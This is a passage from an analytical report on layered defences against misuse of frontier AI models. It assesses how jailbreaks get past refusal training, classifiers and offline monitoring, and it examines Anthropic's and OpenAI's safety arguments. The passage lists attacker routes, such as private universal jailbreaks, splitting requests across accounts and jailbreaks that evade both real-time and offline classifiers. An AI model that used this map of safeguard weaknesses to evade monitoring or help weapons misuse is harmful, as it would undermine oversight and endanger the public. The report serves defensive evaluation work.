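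The predictions in the table already allow for some overlap, because a request counts as successful only if every layer failed on it when tested separately. Multiplying the six layers' separate failure rates would have predicted about 14%, while the measured rate was 57%. The product is far too low because five of the six layers barely reduced the attacker's success, so each of their failure rates mostly measures how often Vicuna answers a harmful request.

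Much of the correlation between layers also came from differences between the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model, the successes in different runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. A high correlation between two layers may therefore show only that some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in the example of the disguised tenth.

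How well the guard model worked depended on the attacker. A second automated attacker got past it on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first, even though it made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A figure for how well layers combine therefore applies to a particular attacker and system. Vicuna is also far weaker than a current frontier model. On Llama 2, which refuses more often, the six layers without the guard model again let through more requests than predicted, 6.3% instead of 1.3%.

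No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable test in which attackers adapt to each combination of layers. In the nearest equivalent, Sharma and colleagues replayed recorded prompts, of which 14% succeeded against refusal training alone and 0.5% succeeded after the researchers added two classifiers. Those figures imply that the classifiers stopped about 96% of the prompts that had got past the main model. This percentage is the conditional recall used in the joint-miss calculation, but it applies only to an early system and to prompts that nobody adjusted after a block. Outside tests of complete products can't measure this recall. Even the tests that distinguish refusals by the service from refusals by the model don't show how the model would have answered the prompts that the service blocked.

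A developer could measure how many of the main model's harmful answers the classifiers catch by switching the classifiers off, collecting the harmful requests that the model answers, and then running the classifiers on those exchanges. The better the main model is at refusing, the more requests this takes. In the comparison of seven models, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports harmful answers in 1,535 of 41,944 cases, or 3.7%. At that rate, a developer would need about 8,200 harmful requests to collect the 300 harmful answers needed to support a claim of 99% recall, even if the classifiers miss none. If the main model answered only one harmful request in 1,000, the developer would need 300,000.

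## What developers' claims of layered defence rest on

Instead of fully testing their combined layers, some frontier developers have published arguments that the layers together are good enough for release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes this argument for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires the safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" such a model. The company says it can't turn this into a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on weapons made with AI. It takes the requirement to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

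### The steps of Anthropic's argument

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months | Expert judgement |
| To get them, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak that leaves most of the model's ability intact | Assumption |
| Refusal training and classifiers make such a jailbreak hard to find | Measurement, partly on earlier classifiers |
| A jailbreak that beats both will still come to Anthropic's attention soon | Assumption |
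| Anthropic can then block it, often within 1 to 10 days | Measurement of the retraining, judgement about the rest |
| Other routes to the same help are unlikely to work | Expert judgement |
| Public universal jailbreaks will be available at most one day in every five to ten | Expert judgement |

Anthropic's argument does not cover attackers who need only brief help from the model. The company provisionally set them aside after consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop. It admits it has no confident view of how likely this threat is, since someone might get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out alone. It also offers less assurance against approaches to these weapons that it did not focus on. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders can't check which approaches those are.

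Anthropic worries most about attackers using a publicly known universal jailbreak. It considers six other routes: finding a private jailbreak, getting one from someone else, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the model, using a stolen copy that another attacker has released, and piecing the answer together from harmless-looking questions. It calls these unlikely but gives no probabilities. Several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. For example, if six independent routes each had a 5% chance of working, there would be a 26% chance that at least one worked.

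Anthropic discounts private jailbreaks because an attacker would have to find one well before bounty hunters and other testers did. Outside experts later found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had missed in one of Anthropic's cascades, which weakens this reasoning.

### What Anthropic measured

The main evidence from human attempts comes from the public challenge of February 2025. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. They worked for an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three hours for the last one. They also had feedback from an automated grader on how complete their answers were, and needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. A real attacker would have no such grader and might take much longer.

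However, the challenge covered only chemical weapons, and the classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones it tested there and had a stricter limit on false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that the deployed classifiers might be less robust.

Automated tests were more encouraging. Anthropic tested the classifiers on recorded attacks that had drawn a detailed answer from the model in earlier bounty testing. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of them and the new ones 98.3%. These figures come close to measuring the classifiers' recall on requests that the main model answers, which is what matters most for layered defence. But the attackers had developed their attacks against an early version of the system and had no chance to adapt them to the new one.

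In another test, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts, all of them variations on 25 biology questions. If results for versions of the same question had a correlation of even 0.1, the test would be about as informative as one with 240 independent prompts.

Anthropic also ran a small trial to test whether a jailbreak helps novices. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. A third had only internet search, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both others. The jailbreak group did not do measurably better than the internet-only group.

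The trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It is better evidence that this jailbreak made the model much less useful, though Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

### Monitoring and rapid repair

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so its argument depends on finding and closing them. To test how well it can close them, it divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, although deployment could add days. The new classifier also raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

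That test measures how well a repair works against existing attacks, but not how long attackers would need to find a way around the repaired classifier.

The public version of the Anthropic report gives no comparable figures for detection. Offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't have to keep up with a conversation. But a jailbreak disguised well enough to get past the real-time classifier may also get past the offline one, and then nobody starts fixing the flaw. Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty systems to see how well they identify people who get past the defences. This would directly measure how often both kinds of classifier miss the same attack, but the report includes no results.

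The estimate that public universal jailbreaks will be available one day in every five to ten is therefore a forecast rather than an observed rate. It depends on how many such jailbreaks appear and how long each stays open. If each stayed open for five days, one day in ten would mean about seven jailbreaks a year, and one day in five about 15. If they appeared at random, an attacker with a 60-day project would have roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one open at the lower rate and over 90% at the higher.

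These openings are of little use to an attacker who needs help throughout the 60 days, but an attacker who can save up questions could gain a great deal by asking them all during one opening. The value of rapid repair therefore depends on the same judgement about sustained help that led Anthropic to leave out attackers who need only a short session.

### A different baseline for harm

In 2026 Anthropic described a similar set of layers for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards: classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. The 2025 report counts the harm that AI adds compared with a world in which attackers have only the tools of 2023, while the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks compares a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment.

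The newer comparison makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, since fixing it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it becomes more lenient as models across the industry improve. If two companies' models had the same weakness, each company could cite the other's model as evidence that attackers had gained nothing. Anthropic used this kind of comparison when it said the bypass that took Fable offline was minor.

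### OpenAI's layers for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's assessment, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless concluded in September 2026 that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The public case for protection against malicious users has these parts:

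| Claim | Public support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The main model refuses most attacks | 91.5% refusal on cyber jailbreak prompts | Measurement |
| Classifiers stop harmful answers that the model would give | Tests of the monitor on a separate set of difficult examples | Measurement, but on different requests |
| Offline detection and account measures stop persistent attackers | A description of the procedures | Expert judgement |
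| The layers fail on different requests | Separate training of biology refusals and classifiers | Assumption |
| The remaining risk is low enough for release | Review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Expert judgement |

Astra scored 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, with both figures measuring the main model alone. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to break earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score badly. A new model with different weaknesses would probably do better on such prompts even if it were no more robust overall. To check that Astra hadn't just learned its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used for training. This makes memorisation less likely to explain the score, but Astra still has the advantage of being newer than the models the prompts were written to break.

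Calculating how many of these attacks would beat the whole system requires the classifiers' recall on the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. About 0.4% of the attacks would succeed if the classifiers caught 95% of those, and about 3.4% if they caught 60%. OpenAI tests its two-tier monitor end to end, but on different examples, so multiplying the two results would not give the share of attacks that both layers miss.

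OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline tools "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. The four guard models in Karne's experiment came from different developers than the main model, Gemma, yet all four did worse on the requests that Gemma answered.

OpenAI has also tested the assembled system. Its red teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't. Known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the company's benchmark, but searches for new jailbreaks found some that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations for these. One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100 chip just to run the model under attack.

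Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent or how many attempts they made, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of such jailbreaks. The testers received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. Records of that feedback could show how often an attack got past one layer but was blocked by another, but OpenAI's summary gives only the overall outcome.

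BioTIER provides an outside measurement of the whole system for biology. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio says models should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless prompts, down from 99% for Sol. BioTIER uses no jailbreaks, so Astra answered about one in six of the risky prompts when simply asked. OpenAI's policy may allow some of these answers, and SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that such answers vary in risk.

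The account-level measures address harm that a classifier can't recognise in a single exchange. OpenAI acknowledges that a user could spread individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, give the monitors more context, or ban the account. These measures can stop someone who repeatedly sets off the monitors, but are less likely to stop someone whose jailbreak never sets them off. A ban also has little effect on an attacker who can open another account unnoticed.

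Google DeepMind's published research shows how a probe and a language model can work together, but testing a component doesn't show how much risk remains in a released system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers the safety frameworks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. This criticism is of the group, so it doesn't establish which of these Google lacks.

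### Is it enough to make attacks slow and costly?

Neither company promises to stop every attack. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. OpenAI said its cyber safeguards for the GPT-5.6 family focus on making malicious use "at scale" harder.

The case for accepting this aim is strongest in biology. Attackers who need help for months have to keep a jailbreak working while the developer repairs classifiers and reviews accounts, and each request gives the developer another chance to detect them. The jailbreak may also make the answers worse. Anthropic adds that few people have a reason to look for these jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a small range of subjects and legitimate users can apply for exemptions. It argues that demanding perfect safeguards would impose burdens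 out of proportion to the benefits.

But only the first attacker has to do all the work of finding a universal jailbreak. Someone who downloads or buys a finished one avoids most of those 50 hours. Anthropic tries to reach the discoverers first, with bounties of up to $26,000. It calculates that this is worth $520 an hour to a skilled person who succeeds in 50 hours, but the calculation leaves out people who fail.

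The argument that attackers need sustained help is also weaker for cyberattacks, because once a model has written a working exploit, the attacker can reuse it without the model. Anthropic's severity scale allows for this: a single dangerous output can justify a higher rating even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. OpenAI's statement that it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer refers to biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI presents the attacker's need for repeated troubleshooting as a hypothesis.

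Rapid repair also requires a developer to accept that something needs repairing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. It credits only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, so he has direct experience of the process as well as an interest in changing it.

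Delay is therefore a reasonable defence against a novice who needs months of help and relies on public jailbreaks, but it offers much less protection against a skilled group that needs only one exploit, or that finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

### Proposals for better evidence

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to developers:

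1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major way of offering a model separately, since safeguards can differ between platforms and types of customer.
4. Specify how the safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more help with biology.
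5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.
7. Add other oversight wherever this access loosens the model's restrictions.

Shared benchmarks would show what harmful content the classifiers miss, but only for the kinds of questions the benchmarks contain. Standard reports of bypasses could show where several layers fail together, if testers attacked the complete system. Assessing each platform separately could also reveal that one lacks a layer, which an average across the model's platforms would hide.

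The GovAI report acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a framework that would assess all of these and combine the results into "safeguard levels". If those levels were based on a separate score for each layer, they could hide joint failures, because two layers can each score well and still miss the same attacks.

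FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, by Timm and colleagues, is more limited. It requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a defined set of jailbreaks built from 67 basic techniques. No known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that other developers already use. Because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, a model may still be vulnerable even if it passes.

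Randomly combining these techniques seems to be a good way to find weak points. On Grok and Gemini, random jailbreaks succeeded most often in largely the same subjects as an expert's jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and subject. This supports using cheap automated tests as a first check, though both models were easy to break and the pattern may not hold for stronger ones.

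The test detects some joint failures because it uses the developer's own API, where a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both the main model's refusals and any real-time classifiers. But a jailbreak that beat every layer on half of the requests in a subject wouldn't count, because FAR.AI's standard is 75%. The results also don't show whether offline monitoring would have caught the attacker later.

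Timm and colleagues recommend adding layers of defence, which they compare to the engines of an aircraft that can land after losing one. That protection depends on the layers, like the engines, failing independently, and engines don't always do so. Contaminated fuel, for example, can stop both.

Anthropic's draft severity scale ranks known jailbreaks. Anthropic intends each of its five levels to be several times as serious as the one below. The company can raise a rating if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly or becomes materially more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones. The rule about combinations accounts for one kind of combined failure, but the scale doesn't record which layers a jailbreak defeated. It also can't reveal harm from unreported jailbreaks.

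Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's later version to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. A shared scale might reduce the disputes over severity that Gleave describes. However, only reported jailbreaks would be rated, so the number of ratings would be a poor guide to how many had gone unnoticed.

Developers could supply some of the missing evidence from their own records. For every jailbreak they learn about, they could search stored traffic for its first use and check whether monitoring had flagged it before anyone reported it. Publishing the results would show how often the offline layer missed attacks that had already got past the real-time layers, and how long each jailbreak kept working. Outsiders could also compare Anthropic's estimate of one day in every five to ten with what happened, at least for the jailbreaks that came to light.
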